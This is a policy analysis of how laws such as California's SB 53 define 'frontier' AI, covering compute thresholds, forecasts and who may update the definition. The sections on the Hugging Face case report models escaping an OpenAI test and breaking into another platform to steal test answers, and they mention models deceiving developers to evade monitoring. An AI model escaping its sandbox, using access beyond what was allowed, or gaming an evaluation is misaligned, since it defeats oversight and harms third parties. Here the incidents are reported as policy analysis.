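The complaint about access was well founded. Campaigners told PoliticsHome that the government had excluded people being harmed by AI while businesses that profit from it set the agenda. The Next Web (2023) quoted a critic who said that the 100 or so guests were mostly world leaders and large technology companies, and an investor who said that start-ups had been shut out.

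The agenda was broader than Stilgoe had feared. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists the spread of AI through society as one of the four main kinds of risk discussed. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reports that Stilgoe was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the final declaration. Defenders of the summit add that it was never meant to cover everything. The British security think tank RUSI argues in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the UK summit's focus on extreme risks complemented wider work at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20.

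Later events also suggest that changing what a summit covers does not reduce the industry's influence. The summit in India had a seven-part agenda that ranged from inclusion to economic growth. Yet The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* reports that about 150 academics attended, compared with many hundreds of people from industry, who dominated the main platforms. Campaigners who want more influence would probably gain more from attending these meetings than from a different word for the models.

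### Rules for how people use AI

Many harms come from less advanced systems, a point Toner and Fist also made, and the practical case against the category builds on this. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. All these harms depend heavily on who uses a system and for what purpose.

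Suppose a landlord buys a program that scores rental applicants and unfairly rejects people from one ethnic group. If its developer trained it with 10^20 operations, it used a millionth of the computation in California's threshold for a frontier model. Replacing it with the most advanced chatbot on the market would not help the applicants. The chatbot's developer might have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the landlord would have no new duties under SB 53.

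A law can instead regulate AI according to the decisions it is used for, such as a landlord's choice of tenant. Colorado's AI law, as legislators passed it in 2024, set duties for businesses that build or use AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, however much computing went into the model. The EU's AI Act also has rules based on use, alongside its rules for general-purpose models. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, contrasted the Act's classification of systems by use with the British summit's focus on the frontier, although it thought the draft Act still had loopholes.

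The privacy group EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) also argue that each rule should be matched to a particular harm. A chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets grocery prices produce different outputs and need different rules. This is hard to dispute, since someone who wants to stop unfair pricing doesn't need to start by asking which company has the best language model.

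Rules that govern particular uses of AI also leave gaps. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, describes a chatbot at Austria's employment agency that steered women towards cooking or nursing and men towards IT. A rule for employment services would make the agency responsible, but the foundation traces such failures partly to underlying models that are marketed as general-purpose but are often poorly suited to general use. The agency may be unable to inspect or correct the model it bought. Fixing that could require duties for the developers of ordinary models as well, which neither a frontier law nor a rule about job advice would impose.

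Misuse of data is another difficult case. If a company takes personal or copyrighted material to train a model, the harm may be complete before anyone uses the model. Privacy and copyright law can deal with that harm at any scale of training. The critics are therefore right that a frontier law is the wrong tool, but a law on automated decisions would not suit the problem either.

### What a narrow category is good for

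Defenders of the category can accept nearly all of this and still want a frontier law, because separate laws can deal with tenants and pathogens. On this view, the category causes trouble only when people expect it to cover AI in general. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced current models but adds that AI governance should not deal only with them.

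Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues for SB 53 along these lines in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It praises the law for covering few models, placing its heavier duties on large companies, and requiring disclosure instead of official approval before release. The firm that sells the landlord's program does not have to write a plan for preventing catastrophes its product could not cause, and the state gets information it can use to improve the rules.

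Reason Foundation also says that this approach builds rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That is a surprising description of a frontier law, since a background paper for the California Assembly called frontier risks "speculative and remote" for now, though potentially catastrophic, and contrasted them with the concrete, common risks of automated decision systems. A more accurate defence is that SB 53 addresses hypothetical harms at little expense, by making companies report what they find. If the reports show nothing alarming, the law will have imposed only some paperwork on a few rich firms.

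Reason Foundation worries that large developers will file quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and that useful findings will be overlooked among them. It also worries that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover harmless models and miss capable ones.

Supporters favor narrow laws for different reasons. Reason Foundation likes that they leave most AI development alone, while the critics want more rules for ordinary systems. A narrow law allows those rules, but legislators still have to pass them. Congress could also pass a national standard for frontier models that blocks state laws on other subjects, including ordinary systems.

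The other main defence is that some harms depend on very capable models and can happen before any customer is involved. In July 2026, according to Wakefield, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers. Laws on hiring, lending or policing would not have applied, but a rule requiring developers to assess and control the models they use internally could have.

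Cal Newport, a computer scientist who is sceptical about superintelligence, draws a different lesson from the same attack. He calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and says the technology involved, an agent built on a language model, is relatively common. If he is right, the law should apply to anyone who runs such agents carelessly, however advanced their model.

### Words, priorities and facts

The dispute over the metaphor is mostly about words. If California replaced "frontier model" with "high-compute model" throughout SB 53, every developer would have the same duties. The EU regulates similar models without using the word "frontier", as did President Biden's executive order. A duller name might have the small benefit of making the models sound less glamorous, but it would not help the rejected tenant.

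Names can still have practical effects. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites research which found that policymakers tend to define AI by its likeness to human performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. The research suggested that the policymakers' approach might steer policy towards future threats. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people in the field have not agreed on which research counts as "AI safety", even though the field attracts grants and has growing influence with policymakers. The label can therefore affect who gets funding and access to ministers.

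Even if both sides accepted the same forecasts, they would still disagree about how much effort to devote to a small chance of catastrophe when people are losing homes or jobs to faulty software now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but would address more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources. An essay on "anticipatory AI ethics" published by the Knight First Amendment Institute defends looking ahead, provided that people stay humble about what they know and consider only futures they can understand reasonably well from present technology. That standard would support preparing for models slightly better than today's more than it would support detailed plans for a distant superintelligence.

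Stilgoe's claim that the risks were "mostly imaginary" is partly factual, and later developments have weakened it. In 2023 the UK government said only that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, and that many experts thought one highly unlikely. That question is still open, but some lesser dangers on the summit's agenda have become concrete, as Anthropic's biological safeguards for Claude Haiku 5.5 show. The same example also supports critics of the category, because Haiku 5.5 is not among the most advanced models.

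More evidence could settle other parts of the dispute. Researchers could test Newport's view of the Hugging Face attack by giving weaker models the same task and tools in a sealed copy of the network and counting how many break out. They could test whether frontier laws crowd out other laws by comparing how much time and money legislatures and regulators spend addressing discrimination and surveillance before and after a frontier law passes.

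From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of the safety incidents that developers report. Readers could learn from these whether frontier models are causing serious trouble, but not whether smaller models cause just as much, because SB 53 requires only frontier developers to report.

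## Does the line at 10^26 operations catch the most capable models?

California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier rules only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That line fails if it covers models that do not pose the risks legislators had in mind, or misses models that do. Forecasts published in 2025 suggested that hundreds of models would soon be above the line. Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 showed that some of the year's leading models were below it.

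### How many models will exceed it

Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection covers only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically important or the best of their time at some task.

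Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on hardware, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010. Finally, it projected how many notable models would appear each year, drew that many at random from the distribution, and counted how many exceeded 10^26 operations.

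The median forecast assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and that somebody has a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In a conservative scenario, investment levels off once the clusters already under construction are finished. In an aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for a cluster costing about $1 trillion.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing devoted to AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average of 3.4, from a published analysis of chip supply and use, and 6.3, the yearly growth in training compute they found in data for 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower rate three times as much weight and acknowledged that this choice was subjective.

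They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this computing to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training total. They divided the total among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, which was weighted heavily towards large models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute.

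| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | Not given here | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | Not given here | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

The two forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch AI's median grows at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 120 models at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models and its compute estimates, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used independent data.

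The number of models a law would cover could differ from both forecasts. Epoch AI counts a reasoning model and its base model as one, as with DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, while a law might count them as two. Kumar and Manning point out that EU law would not apply to models available only outside the EU, such as in China, and might not treat image and video generators as general-purpose. Companies that modify other people's models could increase the number of covered models.

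A large count also doesn't prove that the line covers too many models. Two hundred would be far too many if the category means the leading few. Kumar and Manning found that a moving line, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would catch only 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the category is defined by danger, what matters is what those 200 models could do. Algorithms will probably improve before 2030, so a model trained with 10^26 operations then should be more capable than one trained with the same amount now. If today's model deserves testing, the later one probably does too, however many others there are. A more certain, practical problem is that somebody in the state government has to read what all those developers send in.

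### What Anthropic disclosed

In an article of 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN quotes the article as saying that in many cases the models "used considerably less". Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

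We learn little from "most" alone, because Anthropic releases small, cheap models as well as large ones, and few people would have expected a Claude Haiku to need 10^26 operations. It was more surprising when Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on Twitter that the models below that line included some that had pushed the frontier.

Anthropic did not name them. Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong commenter, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the line and that Opus 5 may be too. If he is right, Opus 4.6 was not a frontier model under California law while it led the Artificial Analysis index.

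Nesov thinks that the Fable and Mythos models used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If Nesov is right, the line catches Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in December 2026. The disclosure covered only Claude models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon is over the line.

Anthropic also did not give a figure for any individual model, so it is hard to say by how much the line misses. An Opus model at 9 × 10^25 operations could cross it with a modest update, while one at 2 × 10^25 would stay below it even if legislators cut the threshold to a third of its current level. California does not require developers to publish this number. The European Commission receives estimates for models above its own threshold, but that does not help outsiders check a count.

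### How an outside estimate goes wrong

Nesov's own revision shows how little it takes to put a model on the wrong side. He had inferred the size of the Opus 4 models partly from what it costs to run them and what profit Anthropic plausibly makes. A model's size then suggests how much text a developer would sensibly train it on. His earlier assumptions were about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. After the disclosure he suggested about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives:

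6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Both sets of assumptions look reasonable, yet their totals differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of the line. Even an outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can be wrong by a factor of two by guessing the wrong number format, because many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The state laws count operations regardless of the numbers' precision.

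The disclosure means that some Claude models may have to come off lists of models above 10^26 operations. It affects the forecasts less. Kumar and Manning fitted theirs to data ending in 2023, and Epoch AI used a spread of models ending in 2024, so bad guesses about the Claude models of 2026 could not have distorted either forecast. But the disclosure casts doubt on their assumption that leading developers would keep enlarging their training runs at the old pace.

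If every model had used a third of the compute that Epoch AI's forecast implied, but training runs still grew 4.6-fold a year, developers would make up the difference in about nine months. The thirtieth model would arrive in the autumn of 2027 instead of around the start of that year, so the forecast would not be badly wrong. The error would be larger if developers had stopped enlarging their runs because they had found that better algorithms were a cheaper way to improve their models.

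Some evidence suggests otherwise. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big pre-training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. This is also a guess. He previously expected 6 × 10^27, though that figure assumed 8-bit numbers.

### Falling below the line

The amount of compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability costs 10^26 operations today and that rate continues, the cost after t years is:

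10^26 ÷ 6^t

The table compares this with a threefold gain, a slower rate chosen to show how much depends on the estimate.

| Years from now | Cost at a sixfold yearly gain | Cost at a threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability is well below the American line after one year and below the European line after about 15 months. At the threefold rate, it takes about 25 months to fall below the European line. Both periods are within the time legislators often need to pass a bill and bring it into force.

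Grok 3 was 22 months old in December 2026. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer could now match it with about one twenty-seventh of the compute. If Grok 3 used only a little more than 10^26 operations, an equally capable model would now need about 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well. California's definition would then cover Grok 3 but not an equally capable model trained later.

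This calculation uses Ho and colleagues' rate for general capability, but the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly, especially if the skill depends on scarce data. New methods also tend to start inside a few large companies. Until others copy or rediscover them, the state laws already cover most developers who can train a strong model below the line, because those developers also have bigger models. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer's frontier models, so they would not apply to the smaller model.

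backslashN worries about what cheaper training means for international agreements that depend on watching large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, reasoned that developers could safely publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may become dangerous sooner. Another commenter drew the conclusion that covert projects would be easier and that a pause in development could not last as long.

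Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. This is a fair correction to the idea that dangerous models can already be trained below the line. But on those figures, a model as capable as Fable 5 would be right at the line, and another improvement in efficiency would put it below.

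The sum also leaves out two other ways to get more ability from the same training total, distillation and letting a model work longer on each question. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability from Mythos 5 through distillation, which would help explain how a model below the line could be so capable. Claude Opus 5.5 scores much higher at maximum effort than at low effort because it works longer on each question.

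### The Hugging Face case

Even when a model is above the line, the law may not apply to what it does. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, two models escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the platform's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that none of these incidents triggered California's law, and that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

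The compute line is unlikely to be the reason. The state's reported explanation was about the incident, and OpenAI did not ask for a lower line when it later requested amendments. OpenAI has not said how much compute the two models used, though, so they may have been below 10^26 operations.

The models' stage of development could better explain a gap in coverage, though SB 53 does not exempt unreleased models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing or deploying a model, and the law also provides for reports on assessments of risk from internal use. A gap could arise early on, before training has used 10^26 operations.

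The definition of a reportable incident best explains the result. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one after somebody steals or tampers with a model's parameters and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone.

Another kind is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. KPMG (2026) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the conduct the state laws cover, so an attack of this type could count. But MultiState (2025) gives the threshold as injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and a theft of test answers falls far below that.

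The remaining kind comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A strict official might have argued that the attack qualified, but would have needed to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not just that they escaped from a test environment, and that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely.

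If the models were already above 10^26 operations, a different compute threshold would therefore not have helped. Even if they had used ten times that much compute, the same attack would still have been too small or too harmless to report under most of the definition.

OpenAI published its request to change SB 53 on 21 August, becoming the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

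The new definition would fix the main problem, because it does not require anyone to be hurt or any minimum financial loss. But it is narrow. An incident in which a model broke into a hospital's computers and disrupted them without exposing confidential information might not meet it. The request would also leave the 10^26 line in place. If one of the Opus models below that line did what OpenAI's models did, its developer would still not have to report the incident.

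Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, according to Pho. Both bills used the same main compute threshold, 10^26 operations, so accepting SB 1047 would not have changed it.

The missed report matters because gathering evidence is one of the law's main purposes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. It lists better information about serious incidents among the things California still needs. A state review in November also recommended wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

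### Would 10^25 be better?

Anthropic has proposed a lower line, in a draft federal bill that treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. The bill, which Anthropic wrote, was circulating in Congress in October 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on Twitter that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

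Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, which the article puts at roughly 10^27. He argued that start-ups and independent developers would therefore have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems. Rich laboratories could absorb those costs more easily, so in his view the rules might protect them from competition.

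Amodei's reasons for wanting a federal law include biological attacks, widespread job losses and the loss of effective human control. These are reasons to regulate powerful AI, but they do not by themselves support one threshold over another. The best argument for a lower threshold is Kaplan's disclosure, which shows that a 10^26 threshold misses some of the models that advanced the frontier.

Sacks's factor of 100 depends on the figure of 10^27, which may be right for the very largest models but is hard to reconcile with what is known about Claude. By Nesov's guesses, Fable 5 was at about 30 times the proposed line of 10^25, and the Opus 4 models were at only about seven times. Any frontier-advancing model below 10^26 was at less than ten times the line. But if Anthropic's next large run does use 1.5 × 10^27 operations, the resulting model will be at 150 times the line.

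His worry about start-ups looks better founded. If the price trend Heim and Koessler cited has continued, the final training run for a model at 10^25 operations now costs a little over $3 million and will cost about $1.6 million by the end of 2028. Research, staff and failed experiments cost extra, but many start-ups could afford a run of that size.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would roughly double the number of models above it by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. The real increase would probably be larger, because Epoch AI's database is more likely to omit models far below the biggest ones, and small developers tend to make such models.

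SB 27 and AB 1, the California bills of December, both combine a 10^25 line with a spending threshold, so a start-up that could barely afford a $3 million training run would avoid the heaviest duties under either bill. Sacks's objection is therefore a good one against a compute line with no size condition, but much weaker against a line combined with a high spending threshold. He said some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies".

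The evidence for a line at 10^25 is also incomplete. Kaplan's disclosure shows that a line at 10^26 is too high to catch every model that advances the frontier, but not that the line has to be as low as 10^25. If the model trained with the least compute among those used 5 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 4 × 10^25 would have caught them all and spared more small developers than a line at 10^25 would. Anthropic could answer this by publishing the training compute for each model.

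Any fixed number would also go out of date. If the line were lowered to 10^25 operations and efficiency improved sixfold a year, a developer could match today's 10^26 models in about 15 months without crossing it.

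## Who should change the definition, and to what

Because a fixed compute threshold can go out of date within a year or two, a frontier AI law also has to specify who may change it. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, compares putting the definition in a statute with leaving it to an agency. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to several kinds of lawsuit that could overturn an agency's definition. An agency's definition is easier to change, and agency staff can develop technical knowledge that most legislators' offices don't have time to acquire.

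The paper suggests that legislators could get some of both by putting a broad definition in the statute and having an agency write and update a detailed one. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed, would have done this in part. A state agency would have set the compute threshold from January 2027, but the requirement that training cost more than $100 million would have stayed in the statute.

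That split could have caused trouble almost at once. If the bill had become law and the agency had wanted to cover the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations, it could have lowered the compute threshold. But a training run of that size probably costs less than $100 million now, so the models would still have been exempt under the cost threshold, which the agency could not change.

Agencies can be slow too. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives estimates of six months to more than four years for a federal rule. The average is about 18 months at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a capability could fall from the American threshold to the European one in about 15 months, which is less than even the shorter average.

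Procedure takes up much of that time. An agency normally has to publish its proposal, take and answer public comments, and then wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A White House office also reviews the costs and benefits of economically important rules, which typically adds several months. These steps can improve a rule. A change to a single number might take less time than average.

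An agency can also skip some steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department's export-control bureau did this in October 2023, when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China. Van Arsdale and Frazier mention an agency that used the same exception for decades to set weekly limits on the volume of farm produce. Congress can also order an agency to update a definition on a fixed schedule, or let it take comments after the rule is in force. An agency can therefore be much faster than a legislature, but mostly when the legislature has planned for it.

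### What American courts would allow

Federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024, and judges now follow an agency's reading only if they find it persuasive.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small" motors, and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Today a court would be more likely to decide for itself which reading was better. "Frontier" is at least as vague as "small", so an agency that had to interpret it without clear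 instructions could expect a similar lawsuit.

The early version of SB 1047 would also have covered models that matched the performance of a 2024 model above the compute threshold. If Congress passed a similar law, an agency might want to publish the equivalent compute figure for each later year, so that developers knew whether the law covered their models. Unless the law explicitly gave the agency that job, a developer could challenge the figure, and the agency might set it cautiously to avoid a lawsuit.

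Under a separate rule, the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a federal regulation on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that tells the Commerce Department to keep the "technical conditions" for frontier models up to date. For ten years the department adjusts a compute threshold. Then somebody invents a kind of AI that needs little compute, and the department adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court might find that Congress never clearly authorised such a large change.

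Authority to change a threshold may not include authority to change the metric it uses. The old export controls on supercomputers show why officials need both powers. Officials kept raising the limit, but the metric eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little good.

A sensible law would let an agency define "frontier model" but state the danger the law is meant to address and list the measures the agency may use, including capability tests, even if the agency used only compute at first. If Congress gave the agency complete freedom, unelected officials would choose whom to regulate, and the law might conflict with the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its power to legislate without guidance. Courts have required little guidance, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935, though some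 lawyers expect it to become stricter.

These doctrines limit federal agencies. They would not prevent California's legislature from letting a state department change the definition in SB 53.

### What Europe and California can do

The European Commission already has most of the powers that an American agency would want. It can amend its threshold, add benchmarks and designate individual models below the threshold. *Legal Considerations* says the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and that it must consider criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

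If the Commission learned that a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations was as capable as the leading models, it could apply the extra duties to that model without changing the threshold. This flexibility leaves developers less certain of their obligations, since staying below the threshold does not guarantee that they are exempt.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given an official a similar power, letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of this power among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology must instead report to the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether and how to update three definitions. The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*,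 lists no end date for this duty.

The text of the statute, in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, gives each definition a purpose:

- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of such models who are at the frontier themselves.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to frontier developers that are well-resourced.

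The term "frontier model" is meant to identify the most advanced models at a given time, but its definition uses a fixed amount of compute. This mismatch could lead the department to either lower or raise the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure that some leading models used less than 10^26 operations is a reason to lower it. Forecasts that more than 200 models will exceed it by 2030 are a reason to raise it, because most of those models will be far behind the frontier. No single compute figure can solve both problems.

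The third purpose is easier to serve, because a spending test would fit the word "well-resourced" better than the current revenue test does.

The California Department of Technology also has to consider comments from interested parties, the thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Compute does better than most alternatives on the last three. The list does not include how well a definition tracks danger, though the department may still consider that as part of the law's general purpose.

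The department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack in July and Anthropic's disclosure in December, so no formal submission could address either event. Officials can still consider later evidence, since the statute requires them to assess recent developments.

The department can recommend a new definition, but legislators must pass a bill to change it. SB 53 became law in autumn 2025 and took effect in January 2026. If an amendment followed the same timetable in 2027, it would take effect about a year after the department recommended it, by which time the department would be due to report again. Reason Foundation thinks the law's value depends partly on California continuing to update the definition. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others similarly lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the state's policy for years.

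### California's review of November 2026

In September 2026, before the department had issued its first report, Governor Newsom ordered a separate review of the state's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and to AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The Government Operations Agency wrote the review after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts.

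The review, which came out on 18 November, mostly recommends new duties and powers. According to the Governor of California, they include:

- baseline safety standards that the state would set, in place of the companies' own
- independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- wider reporting of safety incidents
- verified plans for shutting models down, and state authority to order a shutdown in an emergency
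- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The review also proposes that heavy investment in AI research should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. This would bring start-ups like the invented Birch under SB 53's heavier duties. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed the idea in a statement in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Thomas Woodside, whose organisation co-sponsors the December bills AB 1 and SB 27, also praised the review for correcting the scope of existing state laws.

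The governor's announcement is less clear about which companies the baseline standards would cover. The wording is "all AI companies must follow", which, taken literally, would include a firm that makes spam filters. AVERI described the recommendations as oversight of frontier AI, which is probably what the state means. If the standards did apply to all AI companies, the definition of "frontier" would matter less, but legislators would have to make the standards easy enough for very small firms to meet.

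Heavier duties also make mistakes in the definition more serious. Under SB 53, a developer whose harmless model is wrongly covered has to do some paperwork. Under a law with shutdown orders and limits on research, the same mistake could delay a product or stop a project, and a dangerous model that was wrongly left out would escape much stronger controls. The argument that a crude compute threshold is good enough for a first filter depends on the duties being modest. Under such a law, California would need to choose its threshold more carefully or let developers dispute a model's classification.

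According to Mowshowitz's post on the December bills, AB 1 and SB 27 carry out the review's recommendations and in places go further. AB 1, with its lower compute threshold, appeared more than three weeks before the Department of Technology's deadline, which shows that legislators can move quickly when AI is in the news. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on stronger rules from January and to adjust further where the evidence justifies it. But AB 1's threshold will need revisiting too, and acting quickly after a bad summer doesn't guarantee that legislators will review the threshold every year.

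### If Congress overrides the states

Congress might take the decision away from California. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and, for three years after becoming law, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft and that, as written, it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development.

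There is a good argument for one national definition. A developer in California now also has to follow similar laws in New York and Illinois, and if the three states update their definitions at different times, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another. SB 53 partly provides for a national definition by requiring the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

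An override could also freeze the definition in the states that had acted first, and three years is long enough for better algorithms to make a compute figure obsolete. A federal definition that an agency had clear authority to revise would give developers consistency and let regulators keep up with technical changes. If Congress blocked the states and left the federal definition to a later bill, there might be no one with the power to respond if a new method produced a dangerous model with little compute.

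### What to measure instead

Whoever gets the power to change the definition could set a new compute threshold or measure something else. The table compares compute with three alternatives on two of California's considerations and on one problem that has grown with reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Can a developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | Does it reflect gains from reinforcement learning? |
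|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from its own plans | Roughly, from the use of chips | It counts the operations but not how much they help |
| Score on a capability index | Only by forecasting | Yes, once they can use the model | Yes |
| List of tested capabilities | Only by forecasting | Yes, with enough access to the model | Yes |
| Perplexity | Fairly well, from smaller training runs | Only with access to the model's probabilities | Mostly not |

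Legislators could use a capability index, such as Artificial Analysis' or Epoch AI's, either in a relative definition or to set a fixed minimum score. If California covered any model that scores at least as high as Grok 3, for example, it would also cover a later model that matched Grok 3 with a thirtieth of the compute. A fixed score would account for better algorithms without anyone having to estimate the improvement. It would also cover more models over time, which makes sense if the aim is to catch dangerous models but not if it is to single out the leaders.

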